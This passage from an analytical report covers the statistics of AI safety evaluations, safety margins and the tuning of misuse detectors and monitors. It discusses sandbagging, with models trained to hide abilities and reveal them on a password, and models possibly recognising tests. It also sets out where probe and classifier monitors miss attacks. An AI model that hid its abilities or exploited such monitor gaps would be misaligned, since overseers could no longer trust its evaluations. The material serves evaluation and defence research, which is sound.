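Liu and Saona adjust the payments so that the expert again does best by reporting honestly, then look for the rule that gives the strongest incentive to do research. The best rule again divides reports into those above and those below the prior. Its payments depend only on the prior and the expert's risk aversion, so the client can set them without knowing how good the research will be. Greater risk aversion can strengthen the incentive. In one example, a moderately risk-averse expert would pay slightly more for the research than a risk-neutral one (0.263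 of the maximum payment instead of 0.25), though the amount falls toward zero as risk aversion increases.

The model rests on strong assumptions. The expert can do only one piece of research and chooses whether to do it. Both sides know the prior and what each result would imply. The client also knows exactly how risk-averse the expert is, and the expert's attitude to a gamble does not change with wealth. If the client does not know the expert's risk aversion, they can learn from fixed payments only whether the expert thinks the danger is more likely than not, which is no help when the threshold is 0.1%. Liu and Saona mention the alternative of paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. A better score then means a better chance of winning, so an expert who wants the prize will report honestly however risk-averse they are.

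### Asking experts which outcomes matter

So far the client has chosen the question. A client who asks the wrong one can get an answer that is honest and accurate but still misleading. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager deciding whether to replace an old software system.

| Outcome | Value to the manager | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
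| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

When all four outcomes are considered separately, the old system is slightly better, at 7.60 against 7.45. If the manager asks only about success and failure, the new system looks safer, because it fails 25% of the time instead of 30%. A manager who assumes that the outcomes within each of those two groups are equally likely will switch to the new system, which quadruples the chance of a major failure. Merging only the two successes would have simplified the forecast without changing the decision.

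Ideally, the expert would supply the shortest list of outcomes that leaves out nothing relevant. Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can guarantee this from one expert if the rule must work for every way the client might decide. For some clients no detail matters, so the rule must give its highest score to a report with no detail. The expert can then give that report to every client, including those who need detail.

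Two experts can do better. The first proposes a list of outcomes, which the second may split more finely. The first scores higher for a shorter list, but if the second's additions change the client's decision, the first loses more points than a shorter list could have gained. So the first expert's best strategy is to offer the shortest list that leads to a decision no added detail would change. In a longer version, the first expert can add further detail to show that the original decision was right. The proofs assume that the experts share the same beliefs, care only about their scores and know how the client decides.

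Hudson and colleagues tried the idea on language models that choose tests to help a weaker model compare two pieces of code. When simply asked for tests, Claude Opus 5 proposed almost 14 on average. Insistent requests for brevity cut this to just under 2 but made the tests less useful. Prompts that described the two-expert game gave a better combination of brevity and accuracy than ordinary prompts. That experiment ran only the first turn of the game, so it shows that the description works well as an instruction, but not that the incentives work. Hudson and colleagues also trained eight open models with the game's rewards. Six learned to use fewer tests, and accuracy stayed roughly level in all but one of the eight.

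The same model played every expert in these experiments. A second opinion from the same model can expose a danger that the first expert left out to keep the list short, but not one that the model has no information about.

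## Judging tests that find no dangerous capability

When evaluators test an AI model for a dangerous capability and don't find it, the result is in effect a forecast that the model is safe. How much it should reassure anyone depends on how often a dangerous model would get the same result.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for tests that send a model many prompts and count the harmful outputs. The calculation compares a risky model, which produces a harmful output in a share p of trials (its *harm rate*), with a safe model, which does so half as often. The risky model gets through n independent trials without a harmful output with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the safe model with probability (1 − p/2)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio* of a clean result:

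Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The odds that the model is risky after the test are the prior odds multiplied by Λ. The test provided no information if Λ is 1 and was very reassuring if Λ is near zero. For 520 prompts and a harm rate of 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so someone who initially gave the model a 50% chance of being risky should lower that to about 44%.

The cost ratio determines how small Λ has to be. An action threshold of 1/(1 + R) is the same as odds of 1 to R, so releasing the model without extra protection is the cheaper choice only if

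prior odds × Λ ≤ 1/R

Solving for the number of trials gives

n ≥ ln(R × prior odds) / ln[(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]

The table shows how many clean trials this requires. The figures for R = 100 at even odds are Kaur's, and the others come from the same formula.

| Harm rate of a risky model | R = 100, prior 50% | R = 1,000, prior 50% | R = 100, prior 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 1,372 | 478 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 13,806 | 4,813 |
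| 0.01% | 92,097 | 138,145 | 48,156 |

At even odds, raising R from 100 to 1,000 requires only 50% more trials, while a harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many. Large tests therefore fall short much more because the harms are rare than because the stakes are high.

### Eight test suites and what they can support

Kaur also calculates how often a risky model would get a clean result, and calls this *false certification*. It is the test's false-negative rate, (1 − p)ⁿ.

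| Harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass it 59.4% of the time. The chance that a model with a clean result is risky is a different figure, because it also depends on how likely the model was to be risky before the test.

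The eight suites in Kaur's audit have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. At a harm rate of 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight have that many. At 0.1% it needs 2,995, more than any of them has. To compare two models, a laboratory would need about 3,679 prompts for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench it would have a 22.6% chance. The audit assumes these harm rates and checks only whether the suites are large enough. One suite measures needless refusals and another consists of multiple-choice questions, so a clean result on either would mean something different from a clean result on the others, whatever the suite's size.

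Even a small test can put an upper bound on the harm rate. If n trials produce no harmful output, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a rule that Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for medical trials in 1983. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the upper bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, it is one in 701. Kaur recommends that laboratories publish this bound instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs, since they already have the data.

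The rule becomes impractical for very rare failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs. If engineers can prove an ordinary program correct on all but a small share of its inputs, they only need to test that share. Evaluators of AI models usually have no such proof, so they have to get more evidence from each trial.

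### Why a sharper test beats a larger one

A harm rate depends on the test as well as on the model, since a skilled attacker gets harmful output far more often than a fixed list of prompts does. Kaur therefore generalizes the formula. If a test would extract harmful output from a risky model with probability q₁ and from a safe one with probability q₀, the likelihood ratio of n clean repetitions is

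Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of safe ones, one campaign that finds nothing gives Λ = 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed prompt set needs about 4,400 clean prompts to match that. Three clean campaigns give Λ = 1/729, which is more than enough for R = 100 at even odds. The prompt set needed 9,204 clean prompts to meet that requirement.

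Evaluators who report only how often their attacks succeed against risky models leave out the success rate against safe ones, which readers also need to interpret a failed campaign. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 85% of safe ones, it is still two-thirds as likely to fail against a risky model as against a safe one. Five such failures provide less evidence of safety than one failure of a campaign that distinguishes risky models from safe ones much more sharply.

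These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. To measure q₁, evaluators need a *positive control*, a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability. The rate for safe models is harder to estimate. Evaluators can also easily overcount trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last reply, has run only one trial.

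### Where the assumptions fail

If a safe model is assumed to have half the harm rate of a risky one, or 0.05%, it would complete 9,204 trials without a harmful output only about 1% of the time. A laboratory that required zero harmful outputs would therefore reject about 99 of every 100 safe models. If the laboratory counted harmful outputs instead, a typical safe model would need about 30,000 trials, with about 15 harmful outputs, to produce the same hundredfold shift in the odds.

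The assumption also means that a harmful output can count as evidence of safety. If a risky model has a harm rate of 1%, a single harmful output in 520 trials is evidence for safety, because a risky model would have produced about five. This is reasonable for offensive replies but makes no sense for weapon design, where one reproducible success shows that the model can do it. For such capabilities, it is better to compare against a model that cannot do the task at all. The safe rate is then zero, the number of trials required at a 0.1% harm rate falls from 9,204 to 4,603, and every safe model passes.

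Trials are rarely independent. Test writers tend to write prompts in families of similar wording, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse its near-copies. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur illustrates the resulting confusion with Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which counted harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts but sampled five responses to each. Users receive individual responses, but nobody can calculate the harm rate per response from the published figures.

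A single cause that lets a dangerous model pass every trial, such as a tool the testers forgot to provide, weakens a clean result more than correlated prompts do. If there is a 5% chance of such a cause, a dangerous model gets a clean result at least 5% of the time, however long the test is, so a clean result can shift the odds by at most a factor of 20. At R = 100, starting from even odds, no amount of further testing of the same kind would be enough.

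Test prompts may also differ from real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts had an average textual similarity of about 0.18 to one another and 0.06 to the real queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. Without some reason to think they are alike, a clean test result puts no upper limit on how often a model would fail under real attacks.

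Attackers also get more attempts than testers do. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied tests that split a long task into milestones and start an AI agent at the beginning of each. They reanalyzed a 2024 evaluation in which two of Google's Gemini models each failed all 40 runs, ten at each of four milestones. They then calculated how many attempts an agent could make in real use with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the whole task was no more than 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is only 10.

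The gap comes from how the risk grows with the number of attempts. When each of the four milestones has a small chance p of success, the chance of finishing within B attempts is about Bp⁴ if failures erase progress and (Bp)⁴/24 if they do not. Ten times as many attempts therefore multiply the risk by about 10 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Both results assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than from the testers' prepared starting points, an assumption the testers cannot check with the test itself.

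### Hidden capability and safety margins

Evaluators can only measure the abilities they manage to draw out of a model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR research that found that, on some agent tasks, the method used to draw out these abilities mattered more than the model's version. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the model's abilities. An attacker may also have better tools than the testers or train the model further.

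A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of auditors examined models that other researchers had trained to hide abilities. Further training brought out the hidden abilities, but these models also revealed them when given a password, and a model with its own reasons for hiding abilities might be harder to expose. With ten models and one team of auditors, the study was too small to estimate how often such methods work. Evaluators would need that rate to calculate how much a test that finds no dangerous capability can lower the odds that the model has one. In its *Risk Report* for August 2026, Anthropic concludes that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that they might be better at concealment, or recognize tests more often, than it believes.

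Developers usually use a *safety margin*, acting when a model's test results are still some way below the level they consider dangerous. How wide the margin should be depends on the cost ratio. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, and evaluators expect a determined attacker to get 10 points more out of it than they did, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If this gap follows a normal distribution, the developer should act at the following scores.

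| R | Action threshold | Act at a score of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 99 | 1% | 38 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 35 |

Ten points of the margin correct for the expected shortfall, whatever R is. The rest covers uncertainty about the shortfall and grows with R, so it helps to know the shortfall more precisely. Halving the standard deviation would raise the score for R = 99 from 38 to 44, so fewer harmless models would reach it.

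In practice, nobody knows the shortfall this well. Anthropic's original policy required a sixfold "scaling buffer" between tested models and the danger level, but the company later admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. A buffer without a stated size is hard to criticize or rely on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that may adjust its alert threshold if rapid progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate, and asks for more detail on how the developer ensures the buffer is wide enough.

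### Acting on a capability that testers cannot rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections, although it had not established that they were necessary. The relevant capability threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to show that a model was far enough below that threshold or else to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

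Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on several weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had examined. Anthropic was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold for these protections but could not rule it out, so it added filters that block a narrow class of information about biological weapons and tightened security against theft of the model. It accepted that the filters would sometimes block legitimate work, and kept the option of removing the protections if they proved unnecessary.

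Unequal costs should lead to decisions like this one. The protections were fairly cheap and reversible, so even a small chance of the capability could justify them. At a 5% chance, they would be worthwhile for any cost ratio R above 19. But Anthropic published neither a probability nor a cost ratio, so outsiders cannot check whether the same reasoning would have justified doing more.

The same standard would be much too strict for a more drastic step. In the earlier example of watching, restricting and holding a model, evaluators who could not get the probability below 5% would have a good case for adding filters but a poor one for stopping the release. Evaluators who say "we cannot rule it out" therefore need to specify a probability and an action, and those who never rule anything out give no guidance.

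By February 2026, Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic took precautions in such cases, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

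Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the burden of proof on developers, but as a recommendation for the whole industry. For example, once models can help people with basic training make such weapons, a developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections or better ones, and expects to meet this standard, but does not commit to following all the recommendations if its competitors do not.

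The policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly caused by AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met on November 10, 2026, because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the report assessed a single model, while the declaration concerned the company's overall direction. Anthropic acted on its forecast instead of waiting for a test result that might have come too late.

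### Who should carry the burden of proof

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should have to prove their models safe before release, rather than leaving regulators to find the failures afterward. According to the paper, this would encourage gradual releases and better safety research, but governments would need enough expertise to check the developers' claims. The proof usually takes the form of a *safety case*, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product stays below a regulator's maximum level of risk. Developers have the best access to the model and gain the most from its release, so it seems fair for them to pay for the evidence.

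The main objection is that the proof may be impossible. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical limit, and shows that if the harm rate is below about 0.0014%, a clean result on a fixed prompt set of that size cannot halve the odds that a model is risky. Requiring proof from such tests would amount to a ban, however safe the model was. Other kinds of evidence are harder to measure. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but the attempt revealed ways to improve the argument. Anthropic objects to bearing the burden alone, because less careful competitors would carry on.

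Part of this dispute disappears if the question of who should gather evidence is separated from the question of what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Developers should gather the evidence because they can do so most cheaply. If it is inconclusive, the decision to act should depend on the remaining probability of danger and on how the cost of acting unnecessarily compares with the cost of failing to act. Opponents of a costly measure can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence of danger than opponents of a cheap one. This does not help when people disagree about the prior probability of danger, as they often will for new capabilities.

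### Scoring evaluators after the fact

An evaluator's finding of no dangerous capability can be scored later only if the evaluator makes a claim that someone can check. The simplest such claim is a forecast of a stronger test's result, for example a 3% chance that a specified team with better tools will get the model to complete a specified task within a year. The log score from earlier sections can be applied directly to this forecast. Because the forecast is about the retest, scorers don't have to treat a second clean result as proof that the model never had the capability.

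Scorers should retest a random sample drawn from both the models that evaluators cleared and those they flagged. If they retest only suspicious cases, they will repeat the forecaster's dilemma. Real misuse can expose a false reassurance, but a year without misuse may only mean that nobody tried.

Comparing the findings of two groups of testers can show roughly how much both have missed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes such a comparison for safeguards. The company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters and compared its findings with those of outside participants in a bug bounty between April and September 2026. Suppose one group finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30, with 20 in common, so that together they find 50. If they search independently, the estimated total is 40 × 30/20, or 60, so both have missed about 10. If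 both tend to overlook the same flaws, the true total is higher.

The statistics that apply to a model's test results also apply to an evaluator's track record. If an evaluator clears 20 models and none later proves dangerous, its rate of false reassurance could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 cleared models, none of them later proving dangerous, which is more than any evaluator is likely to see retested soon.

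Evaluators can build a track record faster with smaller forecasts. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required informal forecasts of how much further training and better elicitation would raise a model's test results before the next round of testing. If evaluators gave a probability for each task, they could score hundreds of these forecasts within months. The results would also show the average gap between early and later scores and how much it varies, the two numbers needed to set a safety margin.

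## Scoring and tuning misuse detectors

Missing a cyberattack is usually far worse than blocking a harmless coding question. Yet when Google DeepMind tuned misuse detectors for its Gemini models, it gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and missed attacks only 5. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) justifies these weights on the grounds that attacks are rare, and the arithmetic supports them.

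The weights apply to error rates, and the two rates have very different denominators. If b is the base rate, the expected cost of screening one request, measured in false alarms, is

b × R × false-negative rate + (1 − b) × false-positive rate

The weight on the false-negative rate should therefore be bR, and the weight on the false-positive rate 1 − b. Weights of 5 and 50 fit any combination for which

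R = (5/50) × (1 − b)/b

| Share of requests that are harmful | R that fits the Gemini weights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

If one request in 100,000 is harmful, DeepMind's weights make a missed attack count 10,000 times as much as a false alarm. If one in ten were harmful, a miss would count slightly less than a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues don't give a base rate, so readers can't tell what R they intended, or whether they intended one.

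The ratio of the weights also determines when to flag a request. With these weights, the detector should flag any request whose score is at least ten times as common among attacks as among ordinary requests. If scores are calibrated on a test set that is half attacks, the threshold is 91%. In real traffic with one attack in 100,000 requests, a request at that threshold has only a 0.01% chance of being an attack, which is the action threshold for R = 10,000.

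A third weight, 2, applies to false alarms on "hard negatives", which are legitimate security requests that look like attacks. If every false alarm does the same harm, weights of 50 for ordinary requests and 2 for hard negatives make sense when there are 25 ordinary requests for each hard negative. If there are really 100, the weights imply that blocking a security professional is four times as harmful as blocking anyone else.

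### What the Gemini detectors missed

The detectors are *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while processing a request. Gemini computes them anyway, so running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed for a separate language model to reread the request.

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on 3,175 examples, chose thresholds on separate data and tested on nine further sets: two of ordinary traffic, two of hard negatives and five of attacks. They compared the probes with language models prompted to do the same job. The table shows error rates averaged within each group.

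| Detector | Ordinary requests flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Attacks missed, average | Attacks missed, worst set | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 17% | 12% | 21% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 10% | 19% | 34% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 1.0% | 9% | 17% | 42% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5% | 20% | 29% | 55% | 3.71% |
| Simple linear probe | 0.8% | 10% | 59% | 99% | 6.18% |

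The weighted errors look small mainly because most of the weight is on ordinary traffic, where all five detectors do well. A detector that never fired would score 8.8%. The linear probe scores only somewhat better, and it misses almost every attack in one of the five sets. Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels explain some of the misses but consider all the detectors far from good enough.

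Two of the 16 detectors in the comparison scored worse than a detector that never fires. Their thresholds were set using short requests, and they flagged 44% and 82% of very long ordinary requests. A threshold therefore needs testing on every kind of harmless traffic the detector will screen.

In an earlier version of the study, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 after seeing very high miss rates, which suggests that they chose the weights by looking at the results instead of estimating costs. The two versions of the selected probe can be compared directly by assuming that one request in 100,000 is an attack and that attacks are an even mix of the five sets.

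| | Weight of 5 on misses | Weight of 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests flagged | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Attacks missed | 17% | 29% |
| Cost per 100,000 requests at R = 2,000 | 1,300 | 860 |
| Cost per 100,000 requests at R = 10,000 | 2,620 | 3,160 |
| Weighted error in the paper | 2.64% | 0.88% |

The heavier weight is better once R exceeds about 5,600. The published weighted errors can't be compared to check this, because each was calculated with different weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same mistakes in both versions, yet its weighted error fell from 2.04% to 1.32%. Anyone comparing detectors across papers needs the separate error rates.

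Even at R = 10,000, the selected probe would raise about 1,150 false alarms for every attack it caught. That may be acceptable if a flag only leads to another check, but it would be hard to defend if each flag suspended an account.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A two-stage system clears requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to a slower, more accurate check. The two thresholds follow from the costs. Let k be the cost of the second check, m the share of dangerous cases it misses and f the share of harmless cases it flags. Measured in false alarms, the expected costs for a request with probability p of being dangerous are

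Clear it: pR

Flag it: 1 − p

Send it on: k + pmR + (1 − p)f

Sending it on is cheaper than clearing it when

p > (k + f)/(R(1 − m) + f)

and cheaper than flagging it when

p < (1 − f − k)/(1 − f + mR)

The table gives the thresholds at R = 1,000, with illustrative costs and error rates.

| Second check | k | m | f | Clear below | Flag above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good language model | 0.01 | 10% | 5% | 0.007% | 0.93% |
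| Weaker language model | 0.01 | 30% | 5% | 0.009% | 0.31% |
| Human reviewer | 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 0.061% | 0.45% |

With only one stage, the threshold would be 0.0999%. A second check helps mostly with cases near that level, so a rule that sends on scores near 50% would send the wrong ones. At R = 1,000, even a request that is 99% likely to be harmless should be flagged without a second check, because the good model's 10% chance of clearing a real attack adds more expected loss than preventing false alarms would save. For large R, a second check is worth having only if k + m + f is less than about 1.

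The values of m and f have to come from the cases that reach the second stage, which are harder than average. If the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first, m will be higher than the second model's overall miss rate.

Kramár and colleagues first sent on requests whose probe scores fell within a set distance on either side of the probe's threshold, then searched for the upper and lower thresholds separately. Their best combination of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. It sent on 8% of requests according to the main text, or about 3% according to an appendix. Sending on more made the results worse, since the probe was sometimes right when Flash was wrong. The margins of error are wide, and the researchers plotted the results by trying thresholds on the test data,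 which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is.

Anthropic has run a much larger two-stage search for misbehavior by its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for closer review. That was still more than two million transcripts for each of the four models found, so the second stage also had to be largely automated.

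### Having the model assess its own conversations

Since June 2026 Anthropic has also asked Claude to assess each conversation as soon as it has replied. A short added instruction prompts Claude to state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, 2026). Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment takes little extra computation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts it below 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some separate classifiers.

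On Claude Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, which also makes mistakes. If that classifier finds 80% of real misuse and self-assessment catches 78% of that, the true catch rate of self-assessment could be anywhere from 62% to 82%, depending on how much it catches of the misuse the classifier missed. It does catch some misuse that other methods miss, since Zhang and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse they had not found. For example, 凤凰网 reports that a single customer accounted for more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse.

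In a test of four model sizes, the catch rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, at the same false-positive rate. The training also seems to carry over to new kinds of harm. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, the catch rates for those categories barely fell.

Every night, the system groups the flags by organization, and staff review organizations with several high-priority flags in a day. Grouping can cut false alarms considerably. If each harmless conversation has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, an innocent organization with 100 conversations a day has only a 0.3% chance of five or more flags. If the system catches 78% of harmful conversations, an organization with ten among its 100 would reach five flags about 99% of the time.

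However, real flags aren't independent. A security company may trigger the same false alarm all day because its legitimate work looks suspicious. The number of flags that prompts a review also has to rise with traffic, because an innocent organization with 10,000 conversations a day would average about 100 false flags.

The priority score is useful because one detector covers harms with very different cost ratios. A conversation with a 5% chance of involving a weapon, at R = 10,000, has an expected cost of 500 false alarms. One with a 90% chance of involving spam, at R = 5, has an expected cost of 4.5. Reviewers should read the first conversation sooner even though it is probably harmless. Keeping the probability separate from the severity would let Anthropic check the calibration of the probabilities and change the cost ratios later.

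### Detecting cyber misuse as it happens

A probe can raise an alarm in the middle of a reply, while self-assessment happens only after the model has replied. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word) and takes earlier messages into account. They trained it on about a million labeled passages from agents' work sessions and tested it on 6,282 more sessions.

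The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data when its threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the same passages, caught 72.7%. The probe flagged 5.4% of harmless test sessions. Its detection rate is measured per passage and its false-alarm rate per session, so the two can't be used together in the cost formula. The unit matters because a detector with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each message would interrupt 39% of harmless 50-message sessions.

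The false-positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless sessions are in the test. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, about a tenth of the rate in the main test. The right rate for the cost formula is the one for the service's actual mix of traffic.

Another AI system labeled the passages, except those it couldn't clearly classify. Alfano and colleagues excluded those passages from the scoring. Excluding them is reasonable for training, but it probably makes the detector look better in testing than it would be in use, where it must also handle unclear cases.

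### Matching the measure to the decision

If R and the base rate are known, expected cost is the best measure. Laboratories more often report other measures, each best for a different decision.

| Decision | Measure |
|---|---|
| Choosing a detector before anyone knows the threshold | Area under the ROC curve (AUC) |
| Catching as much as possible within a limit on false alarms | Catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate |
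| Deciding whether the requests that got through are safe enough | Share of passed cases that are harmful |
| Using a fixed number of human reviewers | Harmful cases found among those they can read |

AUC measures performance across all false-positive rates, including many too high for any service to use. Alfano and colleagues compared detectors on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones. Their probe had the highest AUC, but all three language models outperformed it when the measure counted only false-positive rates below 10%. The table shows the probe and one of those models, with thresholds chosen beforehand to flag 1% or 5% of harmless sessions.

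| | Probe | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.962 | 0.953 |
| AUC for false-positive rates below 10% | 0.867 | 0.893 |
| 1% threshold: attacks caught / harmless flagged | 67.6% / 2.0% | 52.7% / 0.1% |
| 5% threshold: attacks caught / harmless flagged | 78.7% / 5.7% | 74.8% / 2.3% |

Of these four settings, one of DeepSeek's has the lowest loss when bR is below about 0.9, and the probe's 5% threshold has the lowest loss above that. With the Gemini weights, bR is 0.1, so DeepSeek would be the better choice even though its AUC is lower. The differences in AUC are small enough that they could be partly due to chance.

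The catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate is easier to interpret, but the choice of false-positive rate needs a reason. A 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. Whether that's tolerable depends on what happens after a flag, so a detector that only alerts reviewers can have a lower threshold than one that blocks conversations.

When misuse is rare, the *false omission rate* (the share of passed cases that are harmful) is low whatever the detector does, even though it seems to measure what matters most for safety. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations with 10 harmful ones, a detector that never fires has a false omission rate of 0.01%, which would meet almost any limit.

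An average can also hide individual requests that a service should have blocked. Suppose a detector passes 99,000 requests that each have a 0.001% chance of being harmful and ten that each have a 50% chance. The expected false omission rate is 0.006%, far below a limit of 0.1%. But at R = 1,000, the chance of harm from each of the ten is about 500 times the action threshold.

A limit on the false omission rate makes more sense when harmful cases are common. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested such a limit on models that return a quick score instead of text, using six datasets in which 44% to 67% of cases were positive. If scores are calibrated, passing everything that scores below 5% keeps the false omission rate below 5%. In practice, this rule and another simple method exceeded their limits in about half of the settings.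 One model's average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 3 percentage points on one dataset and 29 on another, so a threshold chosen for one task may be badly wrong for another.

A statistical test called Learn Then Test reduced the failures to 7.8%. It tries thresholds on labeled data in an order fixed beforehand and counts the harmful cases that each would pass. It accepts a threshold only if a count that low would be unlikely when the true rate of harmful cases among those passed is at the limit, and it stops at the first threshold that fails. Even if none of the passed cases are harmful, establishing a limit of 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 passed cases, a limit of 0.1% takes about 2,300, and a limit of 0.001% takes about 230,000. People would have to label all of these cases, and nobody can observe what would have happened with requests that the filter blocked.

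Human reviewers change the problem of tuning a detector because they can read only a limited number of conversations. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful and its reviewers can read 500.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 78% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.04% |
| Conversations flagged | 10,077 | 450 |
| Harmful ones found by reading up to 500 flags at random | 4 | 50 |

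Detector A may still be useful if its highest scores are accurate enough for reviewers to start there. Its catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate doesn't show whether they are, because it includes conversations further down the list than reviewers will ever read. Flores and colleagues favor AUC when the review quota varies, but AUC also includes performance at quotas of half a million conversations. The laboratory should instead count the harmful cases in the top 500, or add up their expected harm if they differ in severity.

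The chance that the last case reviewers reach is harmful also helps in deciding whether to hire more reviewers. If that chance is 1%, another 100 reviews would find, on average, at most one more harmful conversation. The developer can then weigh finding it against the cost of the reviews.

### What blocked legitimate work costs

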